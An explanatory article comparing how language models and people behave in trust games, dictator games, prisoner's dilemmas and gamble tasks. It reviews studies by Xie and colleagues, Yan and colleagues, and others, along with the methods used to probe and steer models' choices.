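# Trust, cooperation and risk-taking in language models compared with people

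## The human experiments and how models take part in them

Economists and psychologists study trust, cooperation and risk-taking by having people play short games and choose between gambles, usually for small amounts of real money. The rules fit on a page, so an experiment is easy to repeat in another country or with different payments. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving the same tasks to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn to predict text and then generate it piece by piece. Researchers give a model the rules as text and compare the sum or choice it produces with people's answers.

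Researchers disagree about how closely models' behaviour matches people's. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) concluded that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, trusts much as people do. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found that most of the newest models are close to indifferent to risk, which few people are. Both findings depend on a human baseline and on what the researchers counted as similar behaviour.

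### The trust game

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the game that most of this research uses. A sender starts with $10 and passes some amount, N, to an anonymous receiver. The experimenter triples it, so the receiver gets 3N and then returns any part of that, R. The sender ends with 10 − N + R and the receiver with 3N − R. If the sender passes $6 and the receiver returns $9 of the resulting $18, the sender ends with $13 and the receiver with $9. In the 1995 experiment the receiver also started with $10, and so would have finished with $19. The amount sent measures trust, and the share returned, R divided by 3N, measures trustworthiness.

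If players care only about money, senders will send nothing. The two players never meet, so the receiver has no reason to return any money, and a sender who foresees this keeps the $10. Sending nothing and returning nothing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only their own. This outcome is wasteful, because sending the full $10 would turn it into $30 for the pair to share.

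People do not behave this way. EconPort's teaching summary, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, reports that 30 of the 32 senders in the 1995 experiment passed some money, and the average was $5.16. Of the 28 receivers whose sender had passed more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and 12 returned more than the sender had passed. Senders lost about 50 cents on average.

Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 repetitions of the experiment with more than 23,000 participants. Senders passed 50% of their money on average and receivers returned 37% of what they could, according to Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*. When the amount sent is tripled, the sender breaks even if the receiver returns a third of the tripled amount, so at these averages a sender who passes $5 gets back about $5.55. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006)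 notes that senders lost money in many of the earlier experiments.

The averages hide a good deal of variation. In an earlier version of the pooled analysis, Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, found experiments in which senders passed 31% of their money and others in which they passed 76%, and traced about 40% of the variance in trust to differences in procedure. Individuals differ too. Kovacs and colleagues ran the game with 7,236 people in samples representative of six rich countries. Senders passed 60% on average, but the choices clustered: 40% of people sent exactly half, 28% sent everything and only 5% sent nothing. (Receivers returned 34%, a figure that counts their own starting money as part of what they could return, so it does not compare directly with the 37%.)

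### The dictator game

A person might send $5 because they expect to get it back, or because they like to give. The dictator game separates these motives. One player divides a sum and the other has no say, so the first player has no reason to expect repayment. In the six-country study, people gave away 4.3 units out of 10 on average. About half (51%) gave exactly 5, 9% gave nothing and 8% gave it all.

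To compare the trust game cleanly with a dictator game, researchers have to multiply the gift by the same factor in both. The economist James Cox tripled it in both, and people sent $6.0 when the receiver could repay them and $3.6 when the receiver could not, figures that Xie and colleagues use as their human benchmark. The hope of repayment therefore accounts for $2.4 of the $6.0. The data of Kovacs and colleagues also suggest that generosity matters more than expected repayment. The amount a person gave in the dictator game, taken alone, accounted for 12.5% of the variation in how much they sent in the trust game. Expected repayment accounted for 6.6%, and willingness to take risks, measured with a set of lotteries, for 1.3%. Most of the variation remained unexplained whatever the researchers added. Still, in people and presumably in models, the amount sent clearly reflects more than trust,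 so a study that reports it without a dictator game cannot distinguish trust from generosity.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Here two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the version with the most familiar payoffs, each cell gives the row player's points and then the column player's:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
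| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) state this structure in general terms in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. T is the temptation payoff (5), R the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), P the payoff for mutual defection (1), and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. If 2R > T + S also holds, as it does here (6 > 5), mutual cooperation gives the pair the highest total payoff.

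Roughly half of strangers cooperate when they play once. Capraro (2018), in *Women are slightly more cooperative than men*, combined 31 online studies of 7,322 Americans, all of whom had passed a test of their understanding of the incentives, and found cooperation rates of 49.7% for women and 45.2% for men. Rates also vary with the payoffs. Gächter and colleagues tried eight sets of payoffs, and cooperation ranged from 28% to 49% among students who played all eight games, from 40% to 60% among online workers who played all eight, and from 47% to 64% among online workers who played only one. The set closest in proportion to 5, 3, 1 and 0 produced 38%, 40% and 53% in these three groups. Across all their experiments, people cooperated more when the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection was larger.

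The choice of participants can matter even more. *Cooperation in the Gig Economy* (2023) found that 85% of freelancers on the job platform Upwork cooperated with an anonymous stranger, and that the best predictor of a freelancer's choice was how many others they expected to cooperate. A model that cooperates 85% of the time therefore matches the average for these freelancers, even though it is far from the usual human average.

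### Gambles

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 = 10 tokens. To learn what the gamble is worth to a person, an experimenter offers it against a range of sure amounts and looks for the point at which the person switches from one to the other. The sure amount they find exactly as good as the gamble is their certainty equivalent. Someone with a certainty equivalent of 8 tokens gives up 2 tokens of expected value to avoid the risk, and is risk-averse. A person with a certainty equivalent of 10 is risk-neutral, and one with a higher certainty equivalent is risk-seeking. Mikaelson and colleagues offered language models the same gamble against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They add a caution that applies to people as well: the switching point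 alone cannot show whether a person turns down a chance at a large sum because they dislike risk or because they have little use for the extra money.

In 2002 the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published a list of ten choices that became a standard measure of risk aversion. Each row offers a safer option that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person takes the safer option in the first four rows and then switches, because the safer option is worth more on average at 40% ($1.76 against $1.60) but less at 50% ($1.80 against about $1.98). Most people switch later than that. When Holt and Laury multiplied the payments, people became even more risk-averse if the money was real, but hardly changed their choices if it was imaginary.

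Expected value describes these choices badly. The leading alternative is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 and revised in 1992. It changes how both payoffs and probabilities enter the calculation. It replaces each payoff with a value function, which measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now. With the typical figures they estimated in 1992, a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of the same size has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent means that each further token matters a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion, the tendency of a loss to weigh more than an equal gain.

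In place of the probability p, the theory puts a decision weight, which for gains is

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

This function inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. A 1% chance gets a weight of about 5.5%, a 50% chance about 42%, and a 99% chance about 91%. Together, the two functions give the 50% chance of 20 tokens a certainty equivalent of about 7.5 tokens, which is risk-averse because the expected value is 10. They give a 1% chance of the same 20 tokens a certainty equivalent of about 0.75, nearly four times the expected value of 0.2. The same person can therefore avoid an even gamble and buy a lottery ticket. Mikaelson and colleagues used even odds throughout, and acknowledge that such gambles are unlikely to capture this side of risk-taking.

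The reference point also explains framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same payoffs and probabilities are described differently. The theory predicts that a person offered either 10 tokens for sure or an even chance of 20 will take the sure 10. If they are instead given 20 tokens first and must choose between losing 10 for sure and an even chance of losing all 20, the theory predicts that they will gamble. The final amounts and their probabilities are the same in both cases, but in the second the sure option is a loss.

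### How a model becomes a participant

A model takes part through a prompt, a text that sets out the rules and says how to answer. Experimenters differ widely in what else they include. Xie and colleagues added persona prompts, which are instructions to answer as a described person. They had GPT-4 invent 53 people, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background, and told the models to write out their beliefs, desires and intentions before naming a sum. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, instead told the model to imagine being a researcher, showed it how five earlier pairs had played, and had it predict what fraction the next receiver would return. They used the prediction to generate five new pairs and repeated the step 30 times, so that the influence of the starting numbers faded and the model's default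 expectation remained. This measures the model's expectation of receivers, which may differ from how it would play as one.

A model's answer is partly random, so asking once is not enough. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a setting called temperature controls how the software picks one. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives practically the same answer each time. Mikaelson and colleagues used temperature 1, at which the software draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. They offered a model each of their eleven sure amounts 50 times, which shows the amount at which the model switches its choice and how sharply it switches.

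The way researchers collect a model's answer can change the result. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, tested a small Llama model from Meta on a family of cooperation games. When they allowed it to answer only with a single letter, its choices looked almost random. When they had it reason at length through set steps and used a second model to discard illogical replies, its choices resembled those of people. That resemblance depends on the whole procedure, including the filter, so someone who asks the same model only the question should not expect it.

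The people in the six-country trust study knew that one of their games, drawn at random, would earn them real money, up to $40 in the American sample. A model's $10 exists only in the prompt, and often its partner does too. This could matter, because Holt and Laury's participants responded to large stakes only when the stakes were real, and the highlights of *Trust games* report that people send less when they play with a simulated partner. The 50% that people usually send may therefore be the wrong baseline for a model whose partner is not real.

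### Four standards of likeness

The least demanding test is whether a model's average choice matches the human average, and a model can easily pass it by accident. In the study by Cera Palatsi and colleagues, the participants, more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, cooperated 48% of the time across all the games. The Llama model cooperated 40% of the time and Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 57%, so the two models' averages were about equally close to the human one.

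A stricter test compares the spread of choices, and one model usually represents a population poorly on this measure. Cera Palatsi and colleagues note that each model in effect acts as a single subject. They report that in the earliest work of this kind, a GPT-3 model gave the same answer every time, and the researchers had to mix agents with different instructions to reproduce human choices: 52% selfish, 32% intent on the largest total and 15% averse to inequality. Personas can also create variety, though it then comes partly from whoever wrote them. Yan and colleagues compared the whole distribution of each model's predictions with human data from pooled trust games, in which the average return is 37.2% and the standard deviation is 11.4 points. Each observation in those data is the average of an entire experiment. Individual people surely differ by much more than 11 points, since some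 return nothing and some return half, so a model that matched this distribution would still vary too little to represent a group of individuals.

Researchers can also change the task and see whether models and people shift in the same direction and by a similar amount. The Barcelona experiment held the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection at 10 and 5 and varied the other two over 121 combinations, only some of which are prisoner's dilemmas. Across these combinations, the Llama model's cooperation rates rose and fell with the human ones (a correlation of 0.89), while Qwen kept close to the Nash equilibrium, even though the two models looked equally human on average. To predict the results of an experiment that nobody has run, a social scientist needs a model that responds to such changes as people do.

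The most demanding standard is that the model reaches its choice by a process similar to a person's. A person may send $5 out of hope, kindness or habit. A model may write "$5" because it has weighed the same things, or because its training text contains many accounts of people sending $5. Xie and colleagues examined the beliefs and desires that their models wrote down and found that these were consistent with the amounts sent. This is some evidence of a similar process, since a model that picked amounts at random would not produce that match, but a written reason can fit a choice without having caused it. To find stronger evidence, researchers have to examine the model's computation.

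### Looking inside a model

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it to the running total, which is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token it could write next, then turns the scores into probabilities. In a trust game, whatever makes the model more likely to write "5" than "10" has to be in the stream after the last layer.

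A probe tests what information the stream carries at a given layer. Researchers record the stream on many prompts and fit a simple classifier to it, for example to predict whether the partner is described in the prompt as a human or a machine. If the classifier succeeds on new prompts, the stream carries that information, though the model may not use it.

The logit lens applies the conversion that normally follows the last layer to a middle layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Repeating this at each layer shows roughly where a preference for one answer forms. The readings are least reliable in early layers, where the stream is not yet in a form that suits the final conversion.

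Researchers can also intervene on the stream, which is called steering. They commonly record the stream on a set of generous replies and a set of selfish ones, average the recordings in each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a steering vector. They then add some multiple of this vector to the stream while the model plays and check whether the amount sent changes. If it does, the vector has a causal effect on the choice, but it may not work by making the model more generous. It might simply make the model write larger numbers. Good studies therefore also try random vectors of the same length, and tasks in which generosity calls for a small number.

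Unlike probes and steering vectors, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that learns to represent the stream as a combination of a few active features, out of many thousands, and to rebuild the original from them with as little error as possible. Researchers read the passages on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "fairness" or "gambling". They can then turn the feature up or down to see how the model's choices change. Because the label is their interpretation of those passages, and the rebuilt stream always loses some of the original, they still need this intervention to test whether even an aptly named feature affects choices as its label suggests.

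## The view that models trust much as people do

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and some are impossible, such as trying out a new welfare rule on a whole country just to see how people respond. Xie and colleagues argue that language models could fill part of this gap. Older simulations give each simulated person a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, but these formulas leave out much of what affects a real decision, such as who the other person is or how they ask. A language model takes in these details as text. If its choices change with the circumstances as people's do, social scientists could use it to test an explanation or estimate the effects of a policy before they recruit anyone.

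This argument does not require a model to feel trust. However, an estimate with the right sign but only a quarter of the right size would still mislead anyone who relied on it.

### Six games and 53 invented people

Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4, four weaker OpenAI models, and six open models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. Developers have long since replaced all of them, so the results are now mainly a starting point for later work. In each prompt, the researchers assigned the model one of the 53 personas, such as Aisha Patel, a 40-year-old paediatrician in Chicago, or Jamal Thompson, a 32-year-old police officer in Los Angeles. They instructed it to forget that it was an AI and to answer entirely as that person. The model gave the persona's reasons as beliefs (what they took to be true), desires (what they wanted) and intentions (what they had decided to do).

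The researchers counted a model as showing trust if it sent something, stayed within its $10, and gave reasons that fitted the amount. Only the smallest Llama 2 model had much trouble keeping within $10. One GPT-4 persona wrote that it believed in the goodness of humanity and sent everything, while another, an analyst, wrote that it knew nothing about the other player and sent $5. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) objects to this use of written reasoning, arguing that models' explanations are poor guides to what produced their decisions. The fit between reasons and amounts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model writes its reasons first and can simply choose an amount that fits them.

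Xie and colleagues introduced the term "behavioural alignment" to compare models with people. A model is behaviourally aligned with people if the same factors affect its behaviour and its behaviour changes in the same way over repeated rounds. They took three factors from human research and tested each with a pair of games. Comparing the trust game with the dictator game shows the effect of expecting repayment. Two further games vary the probability of a good outcome to test the response to risk. A lottery in two versions, one with a person and one with a plain gamble, tests whether players would rather rely on people than on chance. The last game repeats the trust game with the same partner. In this game, pairs of GPT-4 personas mostly kept up the steady exchange typical of human pairs, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026)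 found that newer models' agreement with people "disappears where it develops".

### Expecting repayment

GPT-4 sent $6.9 in the trust game and $6.3 in the dictator game, where people send $6.0 and $3.6. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the prospect of repayment increases GPT-4's trust as it increases people's. The averages for all the models they compared give a less encouraging picture:

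| | Dictator game | Trust game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $3.6 | $6.0 | +$2.4 |
| GPT-4 | $6.3 | $6.9 | +$0.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | $3.7 | $4.1 | +$0.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | $5.1 | $5.3 | +$0.2 |
| Vicuna 33B | $4.1 | $4.2 | +$0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $3.5 | $3.5 | $0.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | $7.4 | $7.4 | $0.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | $6.4 | $6.2 | −$0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | $5.8 | $5.4 | −$0.4 |
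| text-davinci-003 | $6.5 | $5.9 | −$0.6 |

GPT-4 sends more when it could be repaid, as people do, but the effect is about a quarter as large. The prospect of repayment accounts for 40% of what people send and about 9% of what GPT-4 sends. Even the direction of GPT-4's effect is uncertain, since a one-tailed test gives a p-value of 0.05. Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, showed an equally large effect in the opposite direction, with a p-value of 0.03, and the differences across the nine models average almost exactly zero. Xie and colleagues argue that GPT-4 came closest to people because it was the most capable model. That may be right, but with nine models and differences this small, the result could also be due to chance.

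GPT-4 differs from people most clearly in its generosity. When it gives away $6.3 in the dictator game, it keeps $3.7 and the receiver ends up with $18.9. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* describes similar excess generosity in GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which played trust games, sequential prisoner's dilemmas and ultimatum games (in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing). The researchers estimated the model's dislike of having more than the other player, which they call guilt, at 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. Its dislike of having less was close to that of people, at 0.18 compared with 0.16.

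### Betrayal and bad luck

Trusting someone is a risk, but people do not treat it like other risks. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, measured the difference with a game in which the sender chooses only whether to trust the receiver. If the sender declines, both players get $10. If the sender trusts the receiver and the receiver honours that trust, both get $15. If the receiver betrays the sender, the sender gets $8 and the receiver gets $22.

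Let p be the probability that the receiver honours trust. A risk-neutral sender who cares only about money should trust when the expected value of doing so is at least the sure $10:

15p + 8(1 − p) ≥ 10, so 7p ≥ 2, and p ≥ 2/7, or about 0.286.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each sender for their minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of a trustworthy receiver at which they would trust. If the share of trustworthy receivers in the room fell short of this number, the sender got the sure $10. Otherwise the receiver's choice decided the payoffs. Senders therefore could not gain by misstating their number. On average they demanded 0.54. A second group faced the same payoffs for both players, but a random draw replaced the receiver's decision, and they demanded only 0.32. A third group, who gambled with no second player, demanded 0.37. Of the receivers, 29% honoured trust, almost exactly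 the break-even rate, so most senders turned down a bet that was fair on average.

The same algebra can express the aversion to betrayal in dollars. If the bad outcome is worth u to the sender, the minimum acceptable probability is (10 − u) / (15 − u). At the face value of $8, this is 2/7. To get 0.54, u has to fall to about $4.1, so a sender who otherwise values money at face value treats betrayal as a further loss of nearly $4. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concede that part of this may be a dislike of handing control to someone else. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) found a reluctance to risk betrayal in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States.

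Xie and colleagues gave their models both the trust version and the version in which chance decides. The models handled the idea of a minimum acceptable probability poorly, so the researchers named ten values of p, from 0.1 to 1.0, and recorded how many personas chose to trust at each. GPT-4's share rose with p along a curve close to the human one, while Vicuna 13B's did not. But a rising curve is weak evidence of human-like trust, because a program that only calculated expected value would also produce one, refusing at 0.1 and 0.2 and trusting from 0.3 upwards. The distinctive human result is the gap between 0.54 and 0.32, which Xie and colleagues do not use in their argument. Such a gap would also be hard to interpret in a model given their prompts, because in the chance version they told the model that the other player cannot make any decisions and then asked, "Would you trust the other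 player?"

The comparison is also difficult because the human curve comes from stated thresholds and the models' curves from yes-or-no choices, and people seem to behave quite differently in the two. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, gave students $5, which they could keep or pass to a stranger. If a student passed it on, the experimenters turned it into $20, and the stranger either returned $10 or kept it all. Some students learned that their chance of meeting a trustworthy stranger was 46%, which makes trusting worth $4.60 on average, less than the sure $5. Still, 54% of them trusted, whereas only 29% would bet the $5 on a draw from an urn at the same odds. Raising the chance to 80% increased the share who bet on the urn to 78%, but had a significantly smaller effect on decisions to trust. Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that people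 who set a threshold in advance protect themselves against betrayal, while people who face a particular stranger are reluctant to signal distrust.

GPT-4 shows this preference for people over chance more strongly than people do. In Xie and colleagues' version, 72% of its personas trusted the other player and 21% took the gamble, a gap of 51 points, compared with 25 for people. Too much generosity would explain both this larger gap and the small difference between the trust and dictator games. A sender who keeps the $5 leaves the other player with nothing, while one who trusts gives them $10 or $20, depending on what they do. The gamble benefits nobody else, so a generous player has a reason to trust even without expecting a fair return.

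### Described partners and direct orders

Xie and colleagues also varied the description of the receiver. GPT-4 sent $0.55 more than usual to a woman and $0.21 less to a man, and most of the other models also favoured women. People report a similar leaning. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's study, 40% of participants said they would trust only women and 9% said they would trust only men. Most models also sent more to a human than to another language model.

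The researchers added one sentence to the persona, telling the model either that it needed to trust the receiver or that it must not. GPT-4 and a few others followed both instructions, but most models followed only the instruction to distrust, which cut the amount text-davinci-003 sent by $1.26. Xie and colleagues conclude that trust is easier to undermine than to strengthen, though the wording may have contributed to the difference, since "must not" is firmer than "need to". A one-sentence instruction can change a model's behaviour more than the prospect of repayment changed GPT-4's. Telling the personas to think step by step raised the average amount GPT-4 sent by only $0.02.

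### Where the variety comes from

If one sentence matters this much, a whole invented biography may matter more. The 53 biographies that GPT-4 wrote supplied some of the variety in the models' choices, and they tend to describe admirable people. The examples that Xie and colleagues print include a compassionate paediatrician, a chef with a warm personality and a police officer with a strong sense of justice. None of these examples is selfish or suspicious. Such characters could by themselves raise the amounts that the models send.

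Biographies do not guarantee variety either. The two larger Llama 2 models received the same 53 biographies and still sent amounts that clustered closely. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compared role-playing models' predictions with human trust behaviour at stakes of $10, $44 and $100. The agreement depended substantially on the model's size and on how the researchers elicited its predictions, especially at the higher stakes. Anyone using personas as a sample of people therefore needs human data to check each combination of model and prompt, and collecting that data takes some of the time and money the simulation was meant to save.

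### Expectations without personas

In their main experiment, Yan and colleagues tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026, without using invented senders and receivers. They asked what share of the money each model expects a receiver to return before it knows anything about the particular pair, which they call the model's trustworthiness prior. They used iterated in-context learning, in which each prediction generates the next five pairs that the model sees. A chain starts from a share, r, between 0.1 and 0.9. The five senders always pass $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, which are tripled to $3, $9, $15, $21 and $27, or $75 in all, and each of these dollars is returned with probability r. The model's prediction then replaces r for the next round.

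A calculation shows why the starting value stops mattering. Suppose the model's expectation carries the same weight as having seen receivers handle $17 and return $6.30, or 37%. (These figures reproduce the mean and spread of the human data.) If r starts at 0.9, about $67.50 of the $75 comes back, and combining the two correctly gives (6.3 + 67.5) / (17 + 75), or 0.80. The next round gives 0.72. Each round removes about 18% of the remaining distance to 0.37, so after 30 rounds the starting value has almost no effect. Yan and colleagues ran 30 chains from each of nine starting values, 270 for every model, and the chains typically settled within 20 rounds.

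In theory, if each prediction is a random draw from the model's updated beliefs, the final predictions reproduce its whole prior, including the spread. But the model is prompted for a prediction, and it may well give its best single estimate instead of a random draw. The chains would then centre on the right value but vary too little. In the example above, the standard deviation would be about 8 percentage points instead of the true 11.

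Yan and colleagues compared each model's distribution with the human one by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For every possible share r, this takes the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability and the human probability, then averages the results using the model's probabilities as weights:

D = Σ p_model(r) × log[p_model(r) / p_human(r)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025, came closest to people of the 20 models, with a divergence of 0.130. For two bell curves as wide as the human one, that corresponds to averages about 5 or 6 percentage points apart. GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that receivers would return less than the human average of 37%. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B had priors with two peaks, consistent with predicting two different kinds of receiver.

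These results do not support the idea that models become more human-like as they improve. How closely a model matched the human distribution did not correlate significantly with its rank on LMArena, where users vote on the better of two answers, or with its ability to follow strict instructions. Models that gave more dangerous answers on a benchmark of risky outputs did tend to be closer to the human distribution (p = 0.039), but this correlation would not be significant after the usual correction for testing three benchmarks.

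A model may not play the way it expects others to, so Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play as the receiver after seeing one earlier exchange. When they used its prior to predict the share it would return, the typical error was 0.119. Assuming that every share was equally likely gave an error of 0.161, so the prior does help predict the model's own behaviour. But the human distribution did nearly as well, with an error of 0.127.

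In a second experiment they brought descriptions back, this time of the sender. They drew on a theory from social psychology, according to which people judge others mainly by warmth (whether their intentions seem good) and competence (whether they seem able). Yan and colleagues described four senders who were high or low on each, and fitted GPT-4.1's predictions of how much a receiver would return to them:

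share returned = 0.184 + 0.161W + 0.017C + 0.086WC,

where W and C are 1 for high warmth or competence and 0 for low. GPT-4.1 thus expected a cold, incompetent sender to get back 18%, a cold but competent one 20%, a warm but incompetent one about 35%, and one who was both warm and competent 45%. Competence earned a sender little unless warmth came with it, which fits the human research.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate well-known people and generic characters on both scales. It rated Elon Musk 0.40 for warmth and 0.99 for competence, and Mahatma Gandhi 0.95 and 0.90. From these ratings, the formula predicts returns of 30% for Musk and 43% for Gandhi. Across all the personas, the formula explained 81% of the variation in the returns that GPT-4.1 predicted directly. Both the ratings and the direct predictions came from the same model, so this result shows that its judgements of people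 are consistent with each other. Only an experiment with people could show whether they would treat these senders in the same way.

### Published findings as a source of the match

GPT-4.1 may have matched the human distribution closely because it was recalling the literature, and removing personas does not rule this out. The human distribution comes from a well-known pooled analysis of trust games, published in 2011, and the prompt asks the model to imagine being a behavioural economist who studies such a game. The models Xie and colleagues tested may also have been recalling the literature, since their prompts use the same $10 and tripled gift as the original 1995 experiment.

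Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, show how readily models copy what they read about people. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B abstracts of three analyses of loss aversion, which put the weight of a loss at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times that of an equal gain. The models then made their own choices between gambles, and the more loss aversion the abstract reported, the more they showed. It made no difference that the papers described loss aversion as a bias. The prompt had told the models to use only the information provided, which encourages copying, but another experiment is harder to dismiss. The researchers told models that people prefer 12 units of one invented currency to 11 units of another, with each unit worth the same. This doesn't show which currency people like, because 12 units are worth more than 11, yet the models then favoured the first currency.

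Recall cannot be the full explanation, because GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were presumably trained on much of the same literature and still predict lower returns than people make. Training text can also affect how a model plays the trust game without mentioning the game. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) wrote four matched sets of documents, including news articles, research papers and forum threads, about how people use AI assistants. All four sets covered the same 1,625 situations and differed only in the motive they attributed to users. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3 32B, an open model, on each set. When the copies played Xie and colleagues' trust game with an unfamiliar person, the copy trained on documents about helpful users sent more than the copy trained on documents about exploitative users.

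The difference became much larger when the models saw a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the receiver had returned little. The copy trained on helpful users sent the receiver $4.3, and the copy trained on exploitative users sent $0.08. When Kumar and colleagues attributed the same record to a random device instead of a person, the second copy sent $7.19. This is a far stronger form of the aversion to betrayal that Bohnet and Zeckhauser found in people. The first copy showed little of it, sending $5.4 to the device, about a dollar more than to the person. After training on exploitative users, OLMo 3.1 32B, another open model, also sent less to the person ($1.5) than to the device ($3.5). A model's response to betrayal can therefore change with its training data, and a match with people found in one model may not hold for its successor.

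## The view that each model has its own attitude to risk

Language models differ from one another as well as from people. GPT-4.1's expectations of receivers in the trust game came close to what people do, while GPT-5.2 expected receivers to return less. Some researchers think that each model also has its own stable attitude to risk, much as a person has a temperament. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) describes the risk preferences of 50 models as diverse and stable. If this view is right, a hospital or a bank could measure a model's attitude in one task, predict its behaviour in others, and choose a model whose caution suits the work.

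Risk-taking is only loosely a trait even in people. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They estimated that reliability, the share of the differences between people that does not come from random error, averaged 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks but only 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as lotteries. Scores on different measures were also only weakly correlated. Combining many measures is more reliable. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* reports a reliability of 0.85 over six months for a general risk factor that psychologists derived from 39 measures. A single gambling task is therefore a poor guide to a person's temperament, and the same may be true for a model.

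### Separating perceived danger from action

A model that flies a drone into a gusty corridor may have a high tolerance for risk, or it may have failed to detect the wind. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these explanations by having each participant rate the danger from 0 to 100 as well as act, then comparing how participants acted at the same rating. The study tested 100 people and six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Max) on three tasks, and each model completed 100 trials of each task.

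In the first task, the model flies a drone across a grid of 10 rows and 20 columns. A hidden wind pushes the drone up to three columns left or right, and hitting a wall drains its battery. The model chooses a direction at every step and rates the danger after the flight. To measure caution, Sun and colleagues looked at the steps when the wind was blowing and compared the share of up and down moves, which they count as corrections, with the share of moves towards the goal. But the wind pushes the drone along its row, so moving up or down cannot undo the push, and a model may score as cautious because it steered around more walls. Also, because the rating comes after the flight, a model that flew carelessly and hit several walls may rate the same grid as more dangerous than a model that flew well.

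In the triage task, the model follows a simulated patient's vital signs over up to 12 updates, rates the patient's risk, and assigns one of five urgency levels, from level 1 for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment to level 5 for stable patients who need no resources. Underrating a serious case is worse than raising a false alarm, and Sun and colleagues count a more urgent level as more cautious. In the investment task, the model sees 60 steps of price history for three assets, rates the risk of the market, and divides its money among them. Putting more money into the most volatile asset is a bolder choice.

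### Attitude and sensitivity

Sun and colleagues sorted the actions in each task into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). They then fitted an ordered logistic regression for each model in each task. This is a standard method for outcomes that have an order but no natural unit. If x is the danger rating divided by 100 and Y is the category of the action, then for each k from 1 to 4

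log[P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θ_k − βx.

The left side is the log-odds that the action falls in category k or a more cautious one. The four thresholds, θ_1 to θ_4, determine how cautious the model is when it sees no danger, and the slope, β, determines how quickly its actions change as the danger rises. All the estimated slopes were negative, so higher ratings went with more cautious actions.

The fitted equation gives E(x), the average category to expect at each danger rating. Sun and colleagues measure a model's attitude by the area under this curve:

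area = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx.

Because x runs from 0 to 1, the area is the average of E(x) over all possible ratings, so it lies between 1 and 5. It measures how boldly the model acts overall, and the slope measures how sensitive its actions are to danger.

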